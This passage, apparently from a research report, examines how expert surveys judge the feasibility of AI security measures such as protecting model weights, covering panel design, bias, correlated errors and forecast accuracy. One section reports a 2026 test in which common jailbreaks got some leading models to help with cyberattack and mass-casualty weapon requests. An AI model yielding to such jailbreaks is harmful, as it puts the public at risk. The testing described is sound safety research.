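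Referrals can reach such people. Uuk and colleagues took recommendations from peers, and added people they knew professionally or whose papers they considered influential. Referrals can also introduce bias, because people tend to recommend those who think as they do. The field is also small, so the same names recur. Vijay Bolina, who advised RAND in 2024 and contributed to the SL5 standard, is also one of the twelve people who wrote Gekker and colleagues' agenda.

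Quotas for each field or sector can limit this. Gekker and colleagues aimed for a balance across sectors, and their workshop had seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society.

Researchers can also invite more experts in areas with few answers. O'Brien and colleagues invited 470 people in December 2024, checked which areas lacked answers, and invited 45 more in February. Still, every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy had too few ratings to report, including the privacy area on encrypting a model's inputs and outputs.

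The table compares the panels, and a dash marks a missing figure. The last row covers a different profession, national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed them, and Tkeshelashvili (2026) reports the survey in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

| Study | Invited | Answered | Sectors | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | 303 | 76 (25%) | Academia 40.8%, non-profit 39.5%, industry 7.9%, other 11.8% | AI safety 38.2%, bias 18.4%, democracy 17.1%, chemical to nuclear risks 15.8%, critical infrastructure 10.5% |
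| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 (10%) | About half academia, most others industry or non-profit | Of 43 who said: machine learning or computing 84%, policy 7% |
| Gekker and colleagues, interviews | 30 | 5 (17%) | Government 2, non-profit 2, industry 1 | Cybersecurity 3, AI policy 1, national security 1 |
| Gekker and colleagues, workshop | — | 14 | Industry 7, government 4, civil society 3 | Cybersecurity and AI 8, AI policy and national security 3, both 3 |
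| Gekker and colleagues, effort scores | About 20 | 7 (35%) | — | All AI and cybersecurity, 4 also policy and national security |
| Schuett and colleagues, thresholds | 379 | 166 (44%) | Academia 25.9%, public 24.1%, private 21.6%, civil society 20.7%, other 7.7% | Invited: 268 from an AI policy network, 111 other AI researchers |
| Saeri and colleagues | — | 272 | — | AI experts from many countries |
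| Tkeshelashvili | — | 111 | Policymakers, military planners, technical experts | National security |

The response rates are less exact than they look. O'Brien and colleagues report 10.6 per cent, although 53 of 515 is 10.3 per cent, and they think some recipients may have forwarded the survey to people not on the list. The 44 per cent for the thresholds survey counts everyone who took part, but about 160 people answered the first questions and only about 113 answered the last ones. Its organisers also extended the deadline three times and had the advantage that most invitees already belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

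Respondents' fields matter more than response rates. Uuk and colleagues recruited from five fields, none of which was information security; the closest was critical infrastructure, with eight people. "Advanced information security", the item that covered most protections for model weights, therefore got most of its ratings from people who specialised in something else. O'Brien and colleagues listed "computer science/engineering" as a field on their form but not cybersecurity, so we can't tell how many of the 84 per cent had experience defending networks.

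### People who don't answer, and people who can't

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't in ways that affect the result. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 6 of the 52 people invited from industry replied (12 per cent), compared with 70 of the 251 others (28 per cent). People from industry therefore made up 17.2 per cent of those invited but only 7.9 per cent of those who answered.

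Giving industry its full share would probably have changed the totals only slightly. Suppose that 30 per cent of industry experts and 7 per cent of everyone else thought customer identity checks were infeasible. The total would be about 9 per cent for the panel as it stood and 11 per cent for a panel with 17.2 per cent from industry. A bigger worry is that the six industry experts who replied may not resemble the 46 who didn't. If the six worked on policy and the 46 ran security teams, reweighting the answers could not recover what the security teams know.

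Another 29 experts started the survey but didn't finish it, and Uuk and colleagues excluded their answers. The share of senior experts fell from 33.1 per cent of those invited to 25 per cent of those who answered, and the share of US residents fell from 54.1 to 40.8 per cent. The researchers attribute this partly to running a long survey in August.

A shorter, better-timed survey would do little to bring in people who aren't free to share what they know. An AI company's security staff know which protections the company has tried and which have failed, but their contracts usually forbid them to discuss it. Government officials may know which attacks have worked, but much of this information is secret. Only one of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents gave a government body as their main affiliation.

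Gekker and colleagues gave participants more protection. They held their workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They did not record the first interviews, and only the research team could see the effort scores. Four of the 14 participants came from government, which is a good result for this field. Still, only five of the 30 people they approached for the first interviews took part.

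Organisers can turn to former officials, who may be freer to talk. But the duty of secrecy usually continues after they leave, and their knowledge goes out of date.

Secrecy can also distort the answers of people who do take part. Suppose an expert knows from classified work that a laboratory has opened a certain kind of sealed casing. She can give the casing a low score but can't say why. In a Delphi study, the other experts would see an outlier with no argument and might reasonably ignore it. Organisers could let her mark the answer "reason withheld", though someone with a weak reason could do the same. A separate panel of people with security clearances would be better, because its members could test one another's reasons in private and publish only the range of scores.

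### Rating your own field, or everything

O'Brien and colleagues let respondents choose the categories they knew. This should keep out uninformed guesses, but it produced 546 assessments of 105 areas, or about five each. Uuk and colleagues had all 76 respondents rate every measure, so the 14 specialists in discrimination and bias also had to judge whether information security would reduce chemical and biological risks.

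Specialists may have reasons to rate their own areas generously. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to guide funders, and they had invited people who wrote key papers in the areas that might be funded. Because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't check whether anyone favoured their own work.

One result suggests that the problem was not overwhelming. The respondents who chose to rate research into why deep learning works gave all four of its areas some of the lowest importance scores in the survey, between 2 and 2.67 out of 5. However, only three people rated each area, and they may have been more candid than other respondents.

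As a compromise, researchers could let everyone answer, ask respondents whether they have worked on each measure, know it well or know it only slightly, and report the results for each group separately. If specialists and outsiders agreed, readers could worry less that the answers reflect ignorance or self-interest. If only the specialists were optimistic, researchers should ask them for their reasons.

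### Does profession change the answer?

The thresholds survey offers the most direct comparison between private-sector experts and other respondents. On a scale from −2 to 2, private-sector experts leaned slightly against using the computing power spent on training to pick out systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others leaned in favour (0.79). Private-sector experts also agreed less that the limits of existing tests make it hard to set thresholds based on a model's abilities (0.67 compared with 1.45).

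The second difference is surprising if one expects industry experts to be more doubtful about whether measures are practical. People who build the tests may know that the tests work better than outsiders think, or they may benefit from saying so. Adding industry experts to a panel could therefore make a measure look either more or less feasible.

The comparisons between the private sector and everyone else probably rest on very few people. The averages that Schuett and colleagues published are all consistent with 12 respondents from the private sector and 33 from elsewhere. They also picked out the largest differences from 98 statements, and with so many comparisons, some would look large by chance.

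A respondent's rank may also affect the answer. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asked security leaders and practitioners the same question. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36 per cent of practitioners did. SANS takes the gap as a real difference in perception because the wording was identical. That is plausible, but the two groups were separate, so the leaders may have worked for organisations that were more likely to have a formal programme.

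The survey of national security practitioners includes people missing from most AI panels. Respondents ranged from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Nearly half serve or have served in the Defense Department, according to DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (2026). The institute calls the survey the first unclassified one of the profession.

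These people know things about government that an AI researcher may not. Cybersecurity Dive reports as a key finding that the US government cannot verify leading developers' claims. A Russian news summary, *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), lists the obstacles that respondents named, including underfunded testing, a lack of independent procedures and too few reliable benchmarks. Respondents also worried that officials depend so much on the industry's expertise that they could end up serving the companies they are meant to supervise.

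This affects many of the measures in earlier surveys. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume a competent regulator. People who have worked in government can judge how far that assumption holds, and these respondents doubted it, at least for the United States.

But officials are not better judges of everything. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker says that 70 per cent of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development. The speaker had heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. The officials may have seen classified intelligence, or the scientists may know better how hard the laboratory work is. A panel that included both groups could try to find out which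 explanation is right.

### Experts with something to gain

The people who understand a security measure often sell it, so conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Gekker and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. Three of the twelve team members work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth member co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

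Their disclosure lists seven recommendations that could expand the market for one of these companies, including red-teaming specifications and auditing protocols, which both scored near the top for cost-effectiveness.

RAND had the paper reviewed independently by people who had no financial interest in the affected organisations and who read the full disclosure before they started. It asked them whether any feature of the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is much better than only stating that conflicts exist, because it directs reviewers to where the harm would occur.

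A reviewer reading the finished paper would struggle to notice that a sceptic had not been invited. The disclosure covers the authors, but the tables of participants give only their sectors and fields. Half of the workshop participants came from industry, and one higher score could have moved confidential computing from fourth to first for importance. The researchers could have asked participants which projects would benefit their employers, then published the ranking with and without the scores that posed a conflict of interest.

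Saeri and colleagues rely more on anonymity. The five core researchers declare no competing interests, but say that some panellists who are also named as authors may work for organisations with a commercial or policy stake in AI. They argue that anonymous, pooled answers limit any individual's influence. This is true of one person with an unusual interest, but an interest shared by half the panel would still shape the pooled results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

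An interest in a survey's results need not be financial. Three of the six people who wrote Uuk and colleagues' study worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI rules and that also supported the survey of national security practitioners. An organisation that wants strict rules has a reason to welcome the finding that safeguards are feasible, while a company that would pay for them has a reason to doubt it. A panel that both helped choose would be more convincing than one chosen by either alone.

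### How many experts are enough?

How well a few experts' average rating represents specialists in general depends on how much those experts disagree. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, seven people rated tamper-proofing. Their average importance rating was 3.57, but their answers varied widely (the variance was 1.95). If those seven were a random sample of specialists, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average would run from about 2.3 to 4.9, which is from mild disagreement to almost unanimous strong agreement.

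Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents and mostly agreed (a variance of 0.5), so the interval around their average rating extends only about half a point either way. An equally narrow interval for tamper-proofing would require about 28 raters. Four of the ten areas with the most disagreement concerned hardware and infrastructure security, so these subjects need some of the largest panels even though few people know them well. Since none of these panels was a random sample, the real uncertainty is greater than these intervals show.

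The average answer isn't always what matters in judging feasibility, because one person who knows a way through a defence is more useful than twenty who don't. If one specialist in ten knows of a fatal flaw, a panel of seven has a 48 per cent chance of including none of them. With a panel of 22, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Looking for people who break such defences for a living may take less effort than enlarging the panel.

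### A panel for tamper-resistant hardware

Suppose a government wants to know whether a developer could keep its model weights in a sealed device that also runs the model and resists physical attack. A panel of 24 might look like this.

| Field | Places | What its members can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and casing design | 5 | Whether anyone can build the device, and how long it would take |
| Physical attacks on hardware | 5 | Whether a skilled laboratory could open it |
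| Running large AI models | 4 | Whether a frontier model would fit and run fast enough |
| Data centre operation | 3 | How to cool, repair and replace sealed units |
| Manufacturing and supply chains | 3 | Whether an enemy could alter the device before delivery |
| State intelligence methods | 4 | What a leading state could add to a laboratory attack |

Nine of the 24 places go to people who think like attackers. If one in five such people knew a way in, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none of the nine did. The organisers could find chip designers through papers and patents, and casing designers at companies that make the tamper-resistant boxes in which banks keep encryption keys. They would probably need a government partner to fill the intelligence places.

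If 12 of the places go to people from industry, filling them would take 104 invitations at the response rate Uuk and colleagues got from industry, and there may not be 104 suitable people. About 34 invitations would be enough at the rate Gekker and colleagues achieved for their effort interviews. The organisers should therefore approach people individually, and probably pay them. O'Brien and colleagues considered paying participants in future surveys after falling short of their own target.

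No employer should have more than two places on the panel, and everyone who accepts an invitation should suggest someone likely to disagree with them. After three weeks, the organisers would send more invitations in fields that still had too few members. Members would declare whether their employers make or buy such hardware, and the organisers would publish the results by field, both with and without the members whose employers make it.

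If the organisers do not fill the places meant for intelligence experts, they should limit the question to criminals and commercial laboratories, rather than let chip designers guess what a leading state can do.

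## How far can expert judgment be trusted when evidence is thin?

Even if the organisers of the hardware panel fill all 24 places with the right people, those people can still be wrong, and it may be years before anyone finds out. Fields where the answers are now known give some idea of how wrong experts tend to be.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers asked experts and laypeople to forecast infections and deaths by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the ranges that experts expected to be right 75 per cent of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain half of the outcomes would have to be 1.7 times as wide to contain three quarters. With the same correction, an expert who is 75 per cent sure that a security measure will take 18 to 48 months, with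 a best guess of 30, would have to widen the range to 10 to 61 months.

That factor comes from one informal survey about a pandemic and may not carry over to AI security. Laypeople, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, were less accurate and more overconfident than the experts. Experts' overconfidence is therefore a reason to widen their ranges rather than to ask laypeople instead.

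Another known problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* suggests that anchoring explains part of experts' overconfidence. Several AI security studies gave their experts a starting number. RAND showed interviewees draft scores for each kind of attack, and the malware workshop began from a baseline of 25 per cent. Experts can move away from a bad starting number if they have good data, but without data they have little reason to, so the panel's estimates could repeat a researcher's guess.

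Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. Several chip engineers could probably predict how much confidential computing will slow next year's chips. The question of whether a complete SL5 system would withstand an attack by a leading state is much closer to the second kind, because specialists know a lot about the parts but nobody has observed an attack on the complete system.

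Morgan also thinks words alone are inadequate for expressing uncertainty. One reader might take the "plausibly" in RAND's definition of SL5 to mean 20 per cent and another 60 per cent. In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warned against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to the research a question needs. For a tamper-resistant casing, that research would mean building one and paying a good laboratory to try to open it.

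### When experts are wrong together

Averaging many answers helps because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. It helps much less if everyone has read the same few papers, since a mistake in those papers pushes all the answers in the same direction.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose every expert's error has the same variance, *v*, and any two experts' errors have the correlation *r*. The average of *n* answers then has the variance *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*. If the errors were unrelated, *m* experts would bring the variance down to *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

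> effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Experts asked | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 76 | 76 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the errors of the 76 experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey had a correlation of 0.3, their combined judgment would be worth that of about 3.2 independent experts. Adding another 196 experts would raise that number only to about 3.3. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, because nobody can calculate the correlation until the true answers are known. But errors could easily be correlated, because much of the field uses RAND's security levels, the same advisers appear on several studies, and two of the assessments of chip location checks relied on Brass and Aarne.

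Shared error also doesn't show up in the spread of experts' answers, because it moves them all the same way. If 76 experts estimate how many months a measure will take, with a typical individual error of 12 months and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the typical error of their average is 6.7 months. A researcher who calculated the uncertainty from the spread of the answers would get 1.2 months, making the result look nearly six times as precise as it was.

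Infections and deaths in the pandemic were substantially higher than most of the experts had predicted. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the experts erred in the opposite direction, forecasting a worse outcome than the one that occurred. A larger panel of similar people would not have helped much in either case.

A varied panel may provide more independent evidence than a much larger panel from one profession. Suppose a panel has ten people, five from each of two professions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a profession and 0.1 across professions. They count as 3.7 independent experts, which is more than 76 people from a single profession would. This is a stronger reason than fairness between sectors to put former intelligence officers and chip designers on the same panel. Performance weighting, which gives well-calibrated experts more weight, can't remove an error that all the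 experts share, and discussion may spread it.

Organisers could at least check whether experts are relying on the same evidence by asking each one which two or three sources most influenced an answer. If 60 of 76 people name the same RAND report, readers should treat the result as an interpretation of that report with some professional opinion added.

### One question, two dates

The largest surveys of AI researchers show that even a large panel can give an unstable answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were instructed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

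The combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

The same gap appears in every survey. The table adds two earlier surveys, whose results Grace and colleagues also report, and a later one from December 2024, which the research project AI Impacts published in September 2026. The dates for the last survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

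| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the experts' forecast date for tasks moved by 19 years. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" in the question moved it by at least 56 years. The wording also affected the direction of the trend. From 2016 to 2022, the date for tasks moved a year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

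Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The two questions had different introductions, and only the one for tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents also had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of a job that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date for all occupations.

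A security survey could produce the same effect by accident through the order of its questions. Experts might give a much later date for when a developer could protect its weights from a leading state if they were first asked about trusted chip suppliers, shielded buildings and staff with divided loyalties.

Experts' forecasts also depend on whether they are asked for a date or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 50 per cent chance of being reached, and the other half for its chance by a given year. On the question about tasks, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. A government that asks "When will SL5 be ready?" may therefore get a much earlier date than one that asks "What is the chance that SL5 will be ready by 2029?" The sensible course is to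 ask half of the panel each way and publish both results. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends giving a range of 2048 to 2103 for full automation rather than a single median year.

Researchers can also change the meaning of a result when they report it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts called LEAP, described three scenarios for 2030 and asked members what share of the panel would say, when the time came, that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the scenario of rapid progress was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then returned to the original wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The two statements differ because an expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate,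 but expected 23 per cent of the panel to judge it rapid, would also have answered 23 per cent.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, because their deadlines have passed or the predicted events have already happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18.

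The table combines some of Todd's figures with two from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and Cybench is the set of hacking exercises used in the malware workshop. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a person needs to do them.

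| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
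| Cybench score, end of 2025 | Median forecast | 20 percentage points higher |

Todd's own forecasts for the two test scores were well above most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table shows. The worst miss was in mathematics, where the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had estimated a 7 per cent chance of this by the end of 2027.

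Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection would make the forecasters look more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. On FrontierMath, one group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. A forecaster on another panel, who was more bullish than most, gave a lower figure for a date a year later. Anyone who consulted only the second panel would not have known that an informed group disagreed.

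For security, the most important result may be the error on Cybench, which measures how well models can hack. It was the one clear error that Epoch AI found in the 2025 forecasts. A security measure that takes five years to build has to withstand attackers who use the AI available by then. If experts expect AI to improve more slowly than it does, they will overrate protections that take a long time to build.

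This doesn't mean that experts also underestimate how fast developers can build those protections. A benchmark score can jump when a new model comes out, but a secure data centre needs land, suppliers, permits and staff with clearances. In this respect it is more like the wider economy, where forecasters rightly expected little change.

### Judgments compared with tests

For some safeguards, we can compare experts' feasibility judgments with what happened when somebody attacked the finished product. The best example is filtering a model's inputs and outputs. At least 93 per cent of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' August 2024 survey were classified as finding it feasible.

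In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models against a broad sample of common jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to help with something it should refuse. The requests concerned cyberattacks and weapons that could kill large numbers of people. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports that the safeguards of two models, from xAI and Google, failed too often to meet FAR.AI's minimal standard, while those of the other two, from Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fail in these tests. The cost of breaking a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold.

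The results support the experts on one point, the feasibility of the safeguards. Timm and colleagues say that developers could prevent the failures with public methods that other companies already use in their products. Two companies had safeguards that withstood the common attacks, so safeguards of that strength were clearly feasible by July 2026. The other two had either not adopted the methods or not applied them thoroughly enough. The survey had assumed that developers would carry out each measure well, but not all of them did in 2026.

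The experts' answers are much weaker evidence about stronger attackers. Any competent company can install a filter that reads requests and blocks some of them. It is harder to make the filter withstand common attacks, and harder still to make it withstand a skilled team that studies it for months. Timm and colleagues warn that a model which meets their standard is not guaranteed to be secure. An expert could readily have called filtering feasible with the basic filter in mind, but could reasonably have refused to with the skilled team in mind. Uuk and colleagues' definition did require that developers could implement a measure robustly, but each expert had to decide what "robustly" meant.

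The comparison is rough. The tests measured each model's safeguards as a whole, including its trained refusals, so they do not isolate the effect of filters. The tests also came nearly two years after the survey, and both filters and attacks had changed by then. Even so, a minister who read in 2024 that experts considered filtering feasible, and concluded that leading models would soon have working filters, would have been wrong for half of the models in this sample.

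The same distinction applies to most measures that protect model weights. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has switched on confidential computing, but not that the weights are safe from someone with physical access to the hardware.

### How quickly estimates go out of date

Every estimate of effort depends on an assumption about who will do the work. Until recently, experts could assume that human engineers would do nearly all of it. AI agents now do a large and growing share of engineering at the leading developers, so an estimate in person-years or dollars can quickly become outdated.

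The best evidence of the speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

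Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

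METR's estimate still changed some experts' minds within days. Lifland and colleagues run a project that forecasts when AI will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. After METR's report, all of the project's forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027. They are unusually quick to revise their forecasts, and they may have overreacted to one redacted study. But if people who follow the subject full time can change their dates that much in one autumn, answers that a panel gave two years ago should at least be rechecked, and the AI Impacts survey was already more than 18 months old when it was published.

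What this means for security estimates is a matter of inference, because METR's figure concerns progress in AI at one company and not the building of defences. Suppose that in 2024 an expert estimated 36 months for a measure, half of it for software and testing and half for construction, chip production and official approval. If agents double the speed of the software work and change nothing else, the total falls to 27 months. If they triple it, the total is 24 months. Even if the software took no time at all, the measure would need 18 months. In general:

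> new time = old time × (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here *s* is the share of the work that agents can speed up, and *k* is how many times faster that share goes. Estimates for tools that check attestations or monitor networks, where *s* is close to 1, are probably badly outdated, more so than estimates for SL5 facilities, which depend on buildings and new chips. The correction should also be smaller for recent studies, since experts who gave estimates in 2026 may already have assumed some help from agents.

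If AI agents reduce the effort that projects require, those near the bottom of Gekker and colleagues' cost-effectiveness ranking would probably stay there. Confidential computing scored 0.02, and halving its effort would raise that to 0.04, still far below the tenth project's 0.51. But the order could easily change among projects that are mostly software or writing. O'Brien and colleagues' question about what $10 million would achieve in two years has a similar weakness. They asked it in the winter of 2024 to 2025, and if a dollar now buys more engineering, some areas that looked too expensive for a small grant may no longer be.

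Attackers can also use AI agents. Finding a flaw in a defence is largely software work, so the same progress that shortens the time needed to build a measure may make it less likely to hold. An old survey could therefore overestimate both how long a protection will take to build and how well it will work, and correcting only the timing would make the survey more misleading.

Researchers could make outdated estimates easier to revise by asking experts to estimate the time needed for software, construction and approvals separately, and by stating how much help from AI the experts should assume. Readers could then update one part of an estimate without convening a new panel.

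### Why ask anyway, and how to keep score

When evidence is thin, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is sharper for security measures because many take years to put in place. A developer that wants to be able to withstand attacks by a leading state in 2029 has to choose a site and talk to chip makers well before anyone can test the result.

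Without a survey, the decision still depends on expert judgment. A chief executive who has to decide will ask the head of security or a trusted consultant, who has read the same papers as survey respondents and is just as prone to overconfidence. Survey results have faults too, but they are written down, while private advice usually leaves no record that anyone could check.

Written forecasts also let people learn from their errors. Todd reviewed his own and found two causes. He had not known whether to trust a recent acceleration in AI progress, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20. He says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

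The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publicly grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The predictions were published without probabilities, so we can't tell whether 33 out of 69 is a good result. That depends on whether the forecasters considered their claims nearly certain or long shots.

A feasibility claim can be scored only if it has a probability, a deadline and a test of whether it came true. A panel today could be asked about claims like those below.

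| Claim | What would settle it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| On the next generation of AI chips, confidential computing will cost less than 5% of throughput | Published benchmarks for a named model and number of users | Whether the protection withstands an attack |
| By July 2027, the flagship models of four named developers will all pass a given safeguard test | An outside team runs a version of the test fixed in advance | Attacks that the test does not include |
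| By the end of 2028, a prototype casing for AI chips will survive six months of attacks by a hired laboratory | A funded trial with a prize for opening the casing | Whether a state could do better than the laboratory |
| By the end of 2028, a named developer will have every measure on RAND's SL4 list in place | An independent audit | Whether the measures would stop SL4 attackers |
| In 2027, an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model | Public confirmation of the theft | Thefts that nobody detects or admits |

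The last claim is a real prediction from the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). It is also the hardest to score fairly, because if a state stole a model in 2027 and nobody noticed, the prediction would be marked wrong.

The simplest way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives the casing a 90 per cent chance of surviving and another gives it 60 per cent. They score 0.01 and 0.16 if it survives, but 0.81 and 0.36 if the laboratory opens it, so the first expert is penalised heavily for misplaced confidence. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so an expert's estimates are useful only if their average score over many questions is lower than that.

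Checking whether an expert is well calibrated takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten claims an 80 per cent chance each will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight, just by bad luck. With 40 claims, the chance of 24 or fewer coming true is below one in a hundred. No single panel on tamper-resistant hardware will produce 40 results in a reasonable time, so organisers would have to pool scores across several panels and ask many short-term questions alongside the important long-term ones.

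Some claims can't be scored as they stand. Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if a laboratory with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. This definition is clear and usefully separates ability from willingness, but if no laboratory chooses to try, nobody can show that the claim was false. Similarly, answers to any question that begins "Suppose a developer decides today", including the model question proposed above for weight security, can't be scored if no developer makes that decision.

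Organisers can get round this by adding questions about steps that somebody is likely to take anyway, such as a chip maker's next product or a prototype a government has already funded. They could also ask experts who consider a measure infeasible what demonstration would change their minds. One working system would refute RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was not possible at the time, but a statement that SL5 is feasible can go unrefuted for decades unless it includes a date.

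## Can language models stand in for expert panels?

Rechecking old estimates every year or two would take far more expert time than anyone now pays for. In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz report that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and they test language models as a cheaper substitute for the experts. SaferAI, the research organisation behind the ransomware study described above, reports in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that using human experts for that scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Lorenz and Fritz put the same scenario to a simulated panel in 11 minutes for $11.

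The saving matters most to people who need many estimates. SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios together required thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues used human experts for one scenario and simulated experts for the other eight.

None of these studies tested a simulated panel on whether a security measure was feasible. Most of their questions were about how much AI would help attackers, and one set was about melting ice sheets. The case for using simulated panels on security measures therefore depends on how well they do on these other topics, and on whether the questions are similar enough to questions about feasibility.

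### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz give one language model five roles, those of a defender of company networks, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst with a background in intelligence, and a compliance officer. The procedure follows a human Delphi. Each simulated expert receives the same evidence and separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. A model acting as mediator summarises the answers and the main arguments on each side without attributing them to anyone. The simulated experts then revise or confirm their estimates, and the organisers take the mean or the median.

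Murray and colleagues used a simpler version, with one model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) in five cybersecurity roles. For each hacking exercise, the model identified the steps and their difficulty, made a first estimate, assessed what its range implied, and gave a final figure. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials, so the team used only one.

Unlike a human panel, a simulated panel can also answer again with no memory of its first answer, so organisers can change one piece of evidence, leave everything else the same, and see how much the estimate moves.

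### Tests with known answers

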